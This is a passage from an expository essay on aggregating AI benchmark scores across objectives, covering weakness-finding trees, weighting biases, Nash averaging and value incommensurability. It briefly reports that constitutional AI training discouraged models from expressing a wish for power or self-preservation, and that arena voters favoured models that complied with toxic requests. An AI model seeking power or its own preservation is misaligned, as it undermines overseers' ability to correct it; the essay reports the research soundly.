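In real use, the trade-off between F and G depends on the mix of requests. Suppose a service receives 10 dangerous requests and 200 harmless but alarming ones in a month. On average, F answers 0.5 of the dangerous requests and G answers 2, while F refuses 70 of the harmless ones and G refuses 40. Choosing F therefore means 20 more needless refusals for every dangerous answer it prevents. An operator can judge whether that rate is acceptable, but can't work it out from the single score of 80.

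Either column could be split again. For example, F could score 95% by refusing every request about weapons and drugs, which make up three quarters of the dangerous requests, but only 80% of the rest, which ask for help with fraud. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, "safety", refusing to help with fraud, and the reply to one particular request all count as objectives.

### What narrow objectives cost

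Splitting an objective leaves fewer test items for each part. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent items, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For an accuracy of 70%, this gives 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 items and 10.2 points with 20. The error in the gap between two models is larger still, because both scores are uncertain:

| Items | Standard error of one score | Standard error of a gap | Gap needed for significance at the 5% level |
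|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points | 4 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 6.5 points | 13 points |
| 20 | 10.2 points | 14.5 points | 28 points |

The last two columns assume that the models' errors are independent. Models that answer the same questions tend to fail on the same ones, so the real requirement is usually somewhat lower.

Many narrow objectives also produce false alarms. Suppose an evaluator divides 1,000 questions into 50 topics of 20, and two models both have a true accuracy of 70% on every topic. On average, about 2.5 topics will show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance, and there is a 92% chance of at least one such difference. On the topic where the two models differ most, the gap will typically be about 35 points. The standard correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, raises the gap required for significance from 28 points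 to 48, so the evaluator would miss most real differences.

Splitting a broad objective into topics also makes the results harder to use. Twenty models scored on 50 topics have 1,000 scores, and few buyers will weigh each score. A buyer is more likely to look at the average, or at the few topics she recognises, and so apply her own commensurating function without stating it. Splitting can still be worthwhile, since BenchHub found that nearly a third of model pairs changed order between two broad subjects.

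### A statistical test that chooses the level

Benchmark authors usually fix the level in advance by labelling questions with a subject. Automated methods often do too. QualEval, for instance, has a language model summarize a benchmark as a set number of skills, such as 20. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EVALTREE*, argue that any fixed level will be too broad for some weaknesses and too narrow for others. Their method, EvalTree, builds a tree of skills and looks for a model's weaknesses at every level.

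It builds the tree in four steps:

1. A language model describes the skill that each question requires, leaving out the question's own details.
2. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings end up close together.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into two to ten groups, using whichever number separates them best. It repeats this inside each group until it reaches single questions.
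4. Working upwards from the questions, a language model summarises the skills in each group.

Every group, or node, then has a description and an accuracy. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems about counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

To find weaknesses, the user sets an accuracy threshold, say 60%, and the search starts at the top of the tree. It ignores nodes with fewer than five questions. At each other node, a binomial test gives the probability of so few correct answers if the model's true accuracy were 60%. If that probability is below 5%, the node counts as weak. The search reports a node if it is weak and every subgroup of at least 20 questions directly below it is weak too. Otherwise, the search moves down a level.

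Suppose a model solves 100 of 200 algebra problems. Algebra passes the test, but the model got 75 of 100 right on basic operations and 25 of 100 on abstract algebra, so the search doesn't report algebra. It goes down a level and reports abstract algebra if the larger subgroups within it are also weak.

Narrower nodes need stronger evidence to pass the test. With a threshold of 60%, a node with 200 questions passes if the model's accuracy is 54% or less, one with 20 questions passes at 35% or less, and one with five passes only if the model got every question wrong.

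Because of this caution, the search treats a subgroup that hasn't been shown to be weak as if it were strong. If a model's true accuracy on a 20-question subgroup is 50%, the subgroup has only a 13% chance of being identified as weak. The other 87% of the time, it stops the search from reporting the broader node, even if the model is weak at everything in that node. Zeng and colleagues also don't correct for the number of nodes they test, leaving users to allow for this when setting the threshold.

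Zeng and colleagues checked the method against known answers by inventing a model with ten weaknesses in mathematics. The model solved 70% of the problems that involved none of these weaknesses, 14% of those that involved one, and even fewer of those that involved several. They then used three methods to report ten weaknesses each. Precision is the share of problems under the reported weaknesses that involved a real one, and recall is the share of problems under the real weaknesses that the report covered. Both are averaged over weaknesses, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

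| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

TextDiff gives a language model 50 failures and 50 successes and prompts it to describe the evaluated model's weaknesses. TextDiff and QualEval both produced broad answers, which covered nearly all the real weaknesses but also a lot of mathematics that the invented model could do. One real weakness was solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's coefficients to its solutions. EvalTree's answer named the formulas, while QualEval's was "solving linear, polynomial, and quadratic equations". EvalTree has the best F1 here because F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a developer who must not miss any weakness could reasonably prefer QualEval's list.

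EvalTree also found a node in the LMArena votes where two small models, Alpaca 13B and Zephyr-7B, ranked well above GPT-4. The node's label described inclusive and ethical communication, but the node contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied. Its rating mostly reflects how those voters wanted models to respond to toxic requests. In LMArena's overall rating, these votes are added to the small models' other wins.

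### Splitting by results instead of wording

EvalTree groups questions whose skills have similar descriptions, but models may find two similarly described questions very different in difficulty. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, use the models' own results to decide where to split. At each node, a language model reads the questions and reference answers and proposes ten ways of dividing them, without seeing how any model performed. It then sorts the questions under each proposal, and a formula picks the proposal with the highest gain:

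gain = ½ × (fall in variance within models) + ½ × (rise in variance between models)

The first term is large if each model's results become more uniform within the groups, and the second is large if the models' average scores move further apart within them.

Suppose F and G take a test with 100 dangerous and 100 harmless requests, which is then split into those two groups. Each result is 1 or 0, so F's variance on the whole test is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. After the split, F's variance averages 0.1375 over the two groups, while G's stays at 0.16. The first term averages over the models, so it falls by 0.011. The models' mean scores were equal before the split and are 15 points apart in each group after it, which raises the variance between them by 0.0056. The gain is therefore about 0.008. If neither model's success depends on the length of a request, dividing by length would gain nothing, so TIDE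 would divide the test by danger.

TIDE multiplies the gain by a factor that penalises very uneven groups. By default, it stops splitting when a group would have fewer than 100 questions or the adjusted gain falls below 0.001. That minimum is low, because dividing 500 questions at random into five equal groups would produce an average gain of about 0.0015 for five models with 70% accuracy and independent errors. Showing that a split is real therefore requires results on other questions.

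Chen and colleagues built their trees on 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks and checked the weak groups on another 1,500. They compared five methods on five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In 18 of the 20 model-benchmark pairs, TIDE's weak groups fell furthest below the model's overall accuracy. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the drop was 20 to 33 points for TIDE and 4 to 22 for EvalTree. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on MMLU-Pro, however, EvalTree's weak group was 12 points below the model's overall accuracy, while TIDE's was 1.4 points below.

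TIDE has an advantage in this comparison because it looks for groups with different results, whereas EvalTree builds its tree without using results. An experiment with the selection rule is better evidence for the basic idea. When Chen and colleagues chose among the language model's proposals at random, the average drop shrank from 13.6 points to 1.5. The proposals sounded sensible, but most didn't separate what a model could do from what it couldn't.

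The paper also reports that TIDE predicts the order of a model's weaknesses better than EvalTree. This is much less convincing, because Chen and colleagues used the order in which EvalTree's search outputs nodes. That order follows the tree and doesn't rank weaknesses by severity.

TIDE can also compare two models, which raises the problem of many comparisons again. Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 were 3.3 points apart overall on BBQ, a test of social bias, but 25.6 points apart in one of TIDE's groups. Chen and colleagues describe this as amplifying a small gap, but the overall gap is a weighted average of the group gaps, so the largest group gap can never be smaller. Noise alone usually makes it considerably larger.

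GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were one point apart on MMLU-Pro, but Claude led by 81.0% to 61.9% on reasoning about anatomy. These percentages suggest that groups were smaller than the default minimum of 100 questions, since 17 and 13 correct answers out of 21 would produce them. The gap would be about 1.4 standard errors with 21 questions, which is weak evidence, but about 3.1 with 105 questions, which could produce the same percentages.

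Labels are another source of error. In a tree for a very hard general-knowledge exam, TIDE made groups for algebra, geometry, analysis, discrete structures, and "physical/chemical/biological systems". It had to assign every question to a group, so it put a question about the Father Brown detective stories in the last one. A low score in that group may therefore not reflect a weakness in science.

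### Expert criteria at several levels

Another approach starts from narrow, human-written criteria and groups them into broader ones. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with 10 to 30 criteria per task and 19,356 in total. Each criterion must cover exactly one aspect of an answer and be either true or false. Its author gives it a weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights for faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. These weights are used to combine the criteria into a score for each task, and a model's overall score is the average over tasks.

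Graders still disagree when criteria are this narrow. Two experts who marked the same answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. AI judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.60 for the judge that Akyürek and colleagues used.

The experts also sorted the criteria into 11 categories, such as legal accuracy, handling uncertainty and following instructions. The best model varied by category. GPT-5 led on legal accuracy, Grok 4 Fast led by a wide margin on disclosing legal and ethical risks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was outside the top four overall, did very well at following instructions.

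Akyürek and colleagues then clustered the criteria automatically into finer levels. One branch in finance runs from risk and regulatory disclosure, through compliance with domestic and international law, to compliance with global rules against tax avoidance. In a legal cluster on international corporate tax, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16. A tax adviser would want to know this, but Akyürek and colleagues chose the example because the difference was large, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

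In *CRAFT*, Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether any one level is best for finding weaknesses. They arranged a slightly larger set of PRBench criteria into six levels and looked for the nodes on which a model did worst. They generated training examples for the skills those nodes represented, trained the model on them, and measured its accuracy on other legal and financial benchmarks. They tried selecting weak nodes from the finest level, from the level above it, and from whichever level showed each weakness most clearly. For the last method, they considered only nodes with more than 30 criteria.

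| Level used | Qwen3-4B, law | Qwen3-4B, finance | Llama-3.1-8B, law | Llama-3.1-8B, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finest | 49.0 | 42.6 | 40.1 | 42.9 |
| Second-finest | 47.8 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 42.3 |
| Chosen for each weakness | 50.4 | 47.1 | 50.3 | 43.1 |

Neither fixed level was always better than the other. The flexible method, which chooses a level for each weakness, scored highest in all four comparisons, but two of its leads are too small to mean much. For Qwen3-4B in law, it led by 1.4 points, yet its own score differed by 2.6 points between this table (50.4) and the paper's main results (53.0). The other two leads, of 3.5 and 6.7 points, are better evidence.

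### One general principle or many specific ones

Developers face the same choice when they write the principles that training should instil. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment at Anthropic. In constitutional AI, one model judges another's replies by written principles, and its judgements replace human feedback in training. The researchers first used specific principles, which successfully discouraged behaviours such as expressing a wish for power or self-preservation. They then tried a single principle, roughly "do what is best for humanity".

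The largest models generalised well from that one sentence. They became harmless assistants and expressed no particular interest in power, although the principle didn't mention power. More detailed principles still gave better control over specific kinds of harm. Kundu and colleagues concluded that both general and detailed principles are useful, and that a general principle can replace part of a long list of detailed ones but not all of it.

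Later work at OpenAI supports the case for detail. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) divided good behaviour into narrow statements that an AI grader can mark as true or false, for example that a refusal is judgemental. They used the combined marks as part of the training reward. The resulting model scored 97.1 on an F1 measure of safety and usefulness, and one trained on human feedback scored 91.7. (F1 is a harmonic mean, which would break the tie between F and G by giving them 77 and 80.) But a comparison with human feedback doesn't show that many narrow rules are better than one broad principle.

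Experiments with training data also favour specific targets. Zeng and colleagues generated new mathematics problems to train a Llama model, based either on the weaknesses EvalTree had identified or on a general description of mathematical skill. With the same amount of data, accuracy on MATH improved 2.5 times as much when the problems targeted the identified weaknesses.

Gupta and colleagues compared weaknesses based on single criteria with EvalTree's, which are based on whole questions. Single criteria led to a higher average in seven of eight combinations of model and field. For Llama-3.1-8B in finance, the average was 42.5 with single criteria, 36.0 with EvalTree and 36.6 with examples based on randomly chosen questions. They calculated the margins of error by sampling answers repeatedly, not by repeating the training, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

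These results concern skills that developers already knew how to test. A general principle may be more useful for behaviour that nobody has thought to list, but that behaviour is also the hardest to measure.

### Choosing a level

An objective is too narrow if its scores don't separate models reliably. Suppose the models' true accuracies on a topic average 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 20 questions, only about 19% of the variance in measured scores would reflect real differences between the models. The share would rise to 80% with about 340 questions and 92% with 1,000. An evaluator who doesn't know the true spread can randomly split the questions in half and check whether the models rank in a similar order on both halves.

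If the parts of an objective rise and fall together, splitting it adds little information. The relevant correlation is the one among the models a buyer is considering, not across all models. Noise lowers the measured correlation. If two topics measured exactly the same ability with 20 questions each, and only 19% of the variance in each score were real, the scores would have a correlation of only about 0.19. A low correlation between narrow objectives is therefore a reason to keep them apart only if it stays low after the evaluator corrects for noise, by dividing the correlation by the geometric mean of the two shares of real variance.

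It also matters whether a user would act differently if she saw the parts. The pharmacy would choose G over F. A law firm without foreign clients could ignore the gap in international tax, so a separate score would be clutter for that firm.

These tests can conflict. For example, a set of 20 prompts about biological weapons is too small to separate most models, but few evaluators would want to merge it into a general safety score, because a failure there could outweigh everything else. Writing more prompts is better than merging. A model that handles all 20 safely could still fail on up to 14% of such requests, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would require about 300 prompts with no failures.

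## How splitting and merging objectives changes the result

With equal weights, any change to the list of objectives also changes the weights. Suppose an evaluator splits helpfulness into coding, mathematics and writing, and that for models A, B and C, each model's score on every part equals its original helpfulness score.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Writing | Harmlessness | Mean before the split | Mean after the split |
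|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 65 | 77.5 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 75 | 72.5 |
| C | 55 | 55 | 55 | 90 | 72.5 | 63.75 |

A replaces B as the winner, although no model has changed. Harmlessness has dropped from half of the total weight to a quarter, so helpfulness now has three quarters, and A overtakes B once helpfulness has more than two thirds.

If helpfulness has k parts and harmlessness has l, weighting all parts equally gives helpfulness a share of k/(k + l). Splitting helpfulness into two parts would raise its share to two thirds, the point at which A and B tie. Splitting harmlessness in two instead would reduce helpfulness to one third, and C would win with 78.3 to B's 76.7. An evaluator can therefore make any of the three models win while weighting every part equally.

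Merging objectives, unlike splitting them, reduces their joint weight when all objectives on the list are weighted equally. If a list contains helpfulness, harmlessness, privacy and fairness, and the evaluator merges the last three into "safety", their joint weight falls from 75% to 50%.

The geometric mean has the same problem. B leads A by 74.8 to 60 before the split, and A leads B by 73.5 to 72.4 after it. In a majority vote, A and B tie before the split, and A wins three objectives to one after it. The minimum doesn't change here because the new scores only repeat old ones, but it could fall if a model did worse on one part than on the others.

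### Averaging within groups

Evaluators usually fix this by averaging within groups before averaging across them. If the evaluator first averages coding, mathematics and writing, and then averages the result with harmlessness, the totals go back to 65, 75 and 72.5.

The result then depends on how the evaluator groups the objectives. If the groups are coding and mathematics, writing, and harmlessness, A and B tie at 73.3. If the groups are technical work (coding and mathematics) and conversation (writing and harmlessness), each objective again has a weight of one quarter, so A wins. An evaluator who cares about all four objectives separately and equally has no reason to group them.

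A list of datasets can easily give one category more weight than the others. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) compares an Italian language model with 15 others, using three datasets for mathematics and one for each of six other categories, such as coding and tool use. Mathematics has 33% of the weight if every dataset counts equally, but 14% if every category does.

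Two of the three mathematics datasets are the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school contest. The Italian model beat Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-8B on both editions, but it did worse than all three models on the tests of Italian, tool use and very long inputs. Counting the contest twice favours the Italian model in these comparisons.

### How people weight a divided objective

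Dividing an objective's original weight among its parts would undo the effect of splitting it, but experiments suggest that people who set weights by judgement often don't do this. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the attributes in value trees, diagrams that divide broad objectives into measurable attributes. Each tree had three objectives, specified by three to six attributes.

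People gave significantly more weight to the parts of a tree that were broken down in more detail. This happened with several weighting techniques, though somewhat less with those that derived weights from holistic judgements. Weber and colleagues explain that an attribute comes to mind more easily when it is spelled out.

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* models this as people adjusting too little. They start by dividing the weight equally among the listed attributes, then move towards their real preferences but stop too early. Suppose a buyer wants helpfulness and harmlessness to count equally, but weights the list of four. Equal weights would give helpfulness 75%. If she moves halfway to her real preference of 50%, she ends at 62.5% and B still wins. If she moves less than a third of the way, A wins. An analyst who can estimate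 how far people adjust can work back from their stated weights to their real ones.

Another remedy is to weight the broad objectives first and then divide each one's weight among its parts. This fixes the total weight for helpfulness before anyone thinks about coding, but it can also make the weights more uneven. In *Comparing Hierarchical and Nonhierarchical Weighting Methods for Eliciting Multiattribute Value Models*, 37 non-experts weighted a tree of objectives for choosing between nuclear power, coal, and a mix of geothermal power and conservation. The ratios between their weights were higher when they worked down the tree than when they didn't. This may be partly because the weights at each level are multiplied together, so someone who calls one item twice as important as another at each of two levels ends up with a ratio of four to one.

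Instruction and training help some people avoid giving an objective more weight because it is split into more parts. When university students and local residents weighted the effects of regulating a lake and river system, most students avoided this bias, but nearly all the residents showed it.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that the earlier experiments drew conclusions about individuals from averages over large groups. Such averages tend towards equal weights. For example, if everyone answered at random, each of four attributes would average 25%, so an objective split into three of them would total 75% and appear to gain weight from the split.

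Splitting an objective can also lower its weight, as the experiment in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* found. One explanation the paper proposes is that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes, not how strongly they prefer one to another. Suppose two people always give 100 points to the attribute they rank first, 50 to the second and 40 to the third. If the only attributes are helpfulness and harmlessness, helpfulness gets 67% of the weight from the person who ranks it first and 33% from the person who ranks it second. If an analyst then splits helpfulness in two and both people rank harmlessness first, the two parts of helpfulness together get 90 of 190 points from each person, or 47%, which is less than before for the first person and more for the second.

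### Nash averaging

Some methods detect overlap between objectives from the scores themselves, so nobody has to agree on how to group the objectives. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem using three models, here called P, Q and R. Adding a minor variant of the third task reverses their order. The paper's remedy, Nash averaging, gives the same result with or without the variant, as the last column shows.

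| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Variant of task 3 | Mean of three | Mean of four | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 83.75 | 85.06 |
| Q | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84.75 | 85.00 |
| R | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 87.5 | 85.06 |

Nash averaging treats the table of scores as a game between two players. One picks a mix of models to maximize the expected score, and the other picks a mix of tasks to minimize it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mix. The task player's equilibrium mix supplies the weights, and a model's Nash average is its weighted mean score. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the weight most evenly.

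Here the equilibrium puts about 70% of the weight on task 1, 30% on task 3 and nothing on task 2. The other player's best mix is 61% P and 39% R, which scores 85.06 on both tasks in use. That mix would score higher on the variant, at 85.27, so the task player has no reason to use the variant. An exact copy of task 3 would share that task's 30%. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that exact copies of tasks or models never affect the other ratings. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) explains that this is useful because evaluators can include all their data without first removing overlapping tasks.

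One weakness in this example is that task 2 has no influence, although P leads R by 19 points on it. Another is that the weights can jump, as Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge. If R scored 72 on task 2 instead of 74, that task's weight in the three-task version would go from zero to 29%. Q would rise from last place to a tie for first with P, and R would fall from joint first to last.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, found both problems in real results. They applied Nash averaging to eight game-playing agents on 54 Atari games, after rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1. Four games got all the weight, and four agents tied for first place. When they added a human player and an agent that moves at random, four games again got all the weight, but only one of them, Breakout, had been among the first four.

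On AgentBench, which tests language models on eight practical tasks, Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping and the rest on household tasks. Web shopping was the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first, and GPT-4 ended up tied with GPT-3.5-Turbo. This happened because the task player in the game is designed to pick the tasks that the strongest models do worst. The ranking would be of little use to a buyer who wants a model for all eight tasks.

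The same feature affects Balduzzi and colleagues' claim about Atari. In their analysis of 20 agents, a human player tied with the best AI agents, and they suggest that AI had seemed better than people only because the suite contained too many games that favoured AI. That may be true, but even with a balanced suite, the method would give more weight to games on which the leading AI agents do badly.

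Lanctot and colleagues also object that users can't make one task count more if the method ignores copies of tasks. They prefer a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which solves a similar game based on how many tasks favour each model over each of the others. Copies of a model don't affect the result, so the rule avoids the problem that W, the slightly worse copy of Y, caused for the Borda count. Users can give a task more weight by adding copies of it, but they have to correct for overlap between tasks themselves.

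### Weights from benchmark descriptions

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, look for overlap in what benchmarks are about. As in EvalTree, a model turns each benchmark's description into a list of numbers, and the angle between two lists gives a distance d. The similarity of two benchmarks is

k(d) = e^(−d² / (2h²))

The similarity between two benchmarks is 1 if their descriptions are identical and falls towards 0 as the descriptions move apart. The constant h, which determines how quickly it falls, is a quarter of the median distance between benchmarks. A benchmark's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to every benchmark on the list, including itself. A benchmark unlike any other gets a weight of 1, and five with the same description get 1/5 each.

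We can apply these weights to the mean scores of A, B and C. If coding, mathematics and writing each have a similarity of s to one another and none to harmlessness, helpfulness gets 3/(4 + 2s) of the total weight. That is 50% when the three descriptions are identical (s = 1) and 75% when they have nothing in common (s = 0). B wins only if s is above 0.25, which requires the distance between descriptions to be less than about 42% of the median. Coding and creative writing probably aren't that close, so A would still win. Lin and Lin say that the method works at a finer scale than broad topics. We can use it to detect a benchmark that appears twice, but not to determine how much helpfulness should count in total.

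They use the weights in a fit like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their main dataset has 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, about 10% of the possible scores. To test the weights, they picked one benchmark at a time, added four copies of it, and measured how many places the models moved on average. In some tests, the copies had scores for only some of the models scored on the original.

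| Share of models with scores on the copies | Equal weights | Weights from descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.95 places | 0.63 places |
| 75% | 1.61 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.76 |

With complete copies, the new weights cut the average change in rank by about two thirds, but one model still moved 44 places. Rewording the copies' descriptions raised the average change to 0.96 places. When the copies were only 25% complete, the new weights did slightly worse than equal weights. The original and its four copies each received a fifth of the benchmark's intended weight, so a model with a score only on the original lost the other four fifths.

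Lin and Lin fixed this by computing the similarities separately for each model, using only the benchmarks with reported scores for that model. The average movement at 25% then fell to 0.15 places, and the revised weights beat equal weights in all 88 tests with copies.

A more stable ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. Lin and Lin checked how well each ranking predicted the order of models on benchmarks they had left out. In the stricter of two tests, the correlation was 0.839 with the original description weights and 0.840 with equal weights. In the other test, it was 0.802 and 0.799, respectively. Using all the benchmarks instead of a selected ten raised the correlation by about 0.035 with either kind of weight. This gain was smaller and no longer statistically significant after Lin and Lin removed benchmarks that developers might have run in different ways.

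Similar descriptions also don't guarantee similar results. In a separate collection of tasks, Lin and Lin found no clear link between how similar two descriptions were and whether models did unexpectedly well or badly on both tasks. The weights may therefore reduce the influence of a benchmark that contains new information.

### Choosing a few tests to stand for many

Running every benchmark is expensive, so some suites have a "lite" version with fewer tests. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes two definitions of a representative selection of tests. Both use only the models' ranks on each test.

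The first, positional representation, requires the selected tests to preserve a share of each model's good results. The evaluator chooses a group size g. For every rank r and whole number ℓ, a model in the top r on at least ℓ × g tests in the full suite must be in the top r on at least ℓ of the selected tests. With 100 tests and g = 10, a model that comes first on 23 tests must come first on at least two of the selected tests.

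The selection always needs at least n/g tests (rounded down), where n is the number of tests in the full suite. Procaccia and colleagues give a fast algorithm that repeatedly adds the test that meets the most unmet requirements. It selects at most roughly log m times n/g tests, where m is the number of models. They also show that some suites need nearly this upper limit whatever the method.

Positional representation sets no upper limit, so a model that comes first on 23 of 100 tests could come first on every selected test. It also does not guarantee representation for a model that comes first on fewer than g tests. If only nine of the 100 tests concern safety and a model comes first only on those nine, the selection may include none of them.

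The second definition, positional proportionality, limits errors in both directions. For every model and every r, the share of selected tests on which the model ranks in the top r must be within ε of its share in the full suite. If a model comes first on 20% of all tests and ε is 0.04, it must come first on between 16% and 24% of the selected ones. Any rule that gives points for ranks, on a scale from 0 to 1, will give each model an average within ε of its average on the full suite. Mean win rate is one such rule. Two models whose averages differ by less than 2ε could still change places.

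A selection of at most log(2m)/ε² tests can always achieve this, however large the full suite is, but this bound can exceed the number of tests in the suite. For 120 models and an ε of 0.04, it is about 3,400 tests. Procaccia and colleagues worked with 141 tests and 120 models from BIG-bench, where the bound is smaller than the full suite only if ε is above roughly 0.2.

Searching actual data for the best selection gave much better results. Procaccia and colleagues compared their selections with three existing ones: the 24 of those tests that make up BIG-bench Lite, seven of 34 from HELM, and 12 of 50 safety measures for Californian hospitals. In each case, they found a smaller selection that met a stricter version of each definition than the existing one did. But the people who chose the existing selections may have had other aims, and a selection that represents today's models may not suit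 future ones.

Neither definition corrects an unbalanced suite. If three quarters of the tests measure helpfulness, a faithful selection will give helpfulness about the same influence as it has in the full suite. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to users to make sure the full suite reflects what they want. They also extend both definitions to user-defined groups, such as tests in each language, but these requirements still follow each group's size in the full suite.

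### When overlap should count

A second test of the same ability can be useful even if it shouldn't double the ability's weight. Lin and Lin simulated adding tests while keeping each ability's total weight fixed. Adding new, independent measurements reduced the error in the estimated abilities, but adding copies of existing results did not change it.

A second test of the same ability can justify some extra weight, because averaging the two tests gives a more reliable score. If half of the variance in a test's scores is noise, only half of a model's lead on that test is real on average. If two such tests have independent noise, two thirds of a lead in their averaged score is real on average. The second test therefore justifies increasing the weight on the measured score by a third, but adding it to an equally weighted list doubles the ability's weight relative to each of the other objectives.

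The number of benchmarks for an ability is a poor guide to how much that ability should count, because it depends on how easy the ability is to test as well as, perhaps, how much people value it. There are many coding tests partly because many people use models to write code, but also because code is easy to check automatically, unlike tact.

The two editions of AIME are good candidates for merging because each has only 30 problems. A model with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 8.4 points on one edition and 5.9 on both together. An evaluator can treat them as one 60-problem test with a single weight. GSM8K, the third mathematics dataset that Sassella and colleagues used, has 1,319 much easier problems. If all three datasets were pooled, 96% of the questions would come from GSM8K, so an evaluator who wants hard mathematics to count should average the combined AIME score and the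 GSM8K score instead.

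## Comparing models without a single score

Anyone who looks for better weights or a fairer rule assumes that a correct ranking of the models exists, at least for a given buyer. Some philosophers deny that certain choices have a correct ranking. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that many people who believe in several basic values think nobody can trade those values off against each other, and that benchmarks built on trade-offs are incompatible with this view.

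### Incommensurable and incomparable

In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Ruth Chang separates two ideas that people often confuse. Two things are incommensurable if no unit can measure the value of both. They are incomparable if no positive relation holds between them, such as one being better or both being equally good. Incomparable things are always incommensurable, but people can often compare incommensurable things. For example, no unit measures both justice and mercy, but the justice of proportionate punishment adds more to a state's legitimacy than the mercy of a traffic warden who lets one driver off.

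Helpfulness and harmlessness have no natural unit in common, but almost any buyer would choose a model that scores 90 on helpfulness and 85 on harmlessness over one that scores 20 and 86. The lack of a common unit therefore doesn't rule out a ranking, or even a commensurating function, because the function's numbers may indicate only the order of the models.

The small-improvement argument is a stronger objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. They don't seem equally good either, because if they were, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be.

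Suppose a buyer compares model A (90 for helpfulness, 40 for harmlessness) with model C (55 and 90) and finds neither better. If A's helpfulness then rises to 91, the improved model is better than A, so it would also be better than C if A and C were equally good. If the buyer still finds neither the improved model nor C better, A and C were not equally good. No commensurating function that increases with helpfulness can match her judgements, because it would have to give A and C the same number and would then rank the improved model above C.

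The encyclopedia and *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) call any such pair incommensurable, but Chang uses the word differently. Wang also uses a clearer name, "hard choice".

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that the options in some hard choices are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this fourth relation, alongside better, worse and equal, being "on a par". For example, Mozart was neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal, but it still makes sense to compare them.

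Chang's chaining argument also applies to the models. If we lower A's helpfulness one point at a time until it reaches 20, the final model is clearly worse than C, and therefore comparable with it. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect can't make comparable things incomparable. Every model in the chain, including A, must then be comparable with C. If A is neither better nor worse than C, nor equal to it, some fourth relation must hold between them.

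*Parity and Comparability* (2016) objects that her principle may assume what she needs to prove, because it leaves very little room for incomparability. Arguments that rely on a chain of small steps are also notoriously unreliable. For example, a man who loses all his hair becomes bald, even though the loss of a single hair never seems to make him so.

For Chang, a choice is justified only if the options are comparable, so parity could justify choosing either A or C. Amartya Sen's looser standard requires only that no available option is better than the chosen one, so the buyer may choose either A or C even if they are incomparable.

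### Can an optimiser recognise a hard choice?

Wang applies this debate to AI agents that pursue several objectives at once. The planner in a self-driving car, for instance, picks a route by minimising a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights through test scenarios, and according to Wang, nobody claims the weights are a defensible ethical judgement about risk.

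Wang argues that no such system can recognise a hard choice. A weighted sum either ranks two options or makes them equal. The other standard method, which outputs the Pareto set, doesn't separate hard choices from easy ones. If the objectives include preventing atrocities and eating cake, then preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be in the set, though nobody would hesitate between them. The method also doesn't separate hard choices from ties. If one basket of fruit has more apples and another has more oranges, both are in the Pareto set whether a shopper likes them equally or can't rank them.

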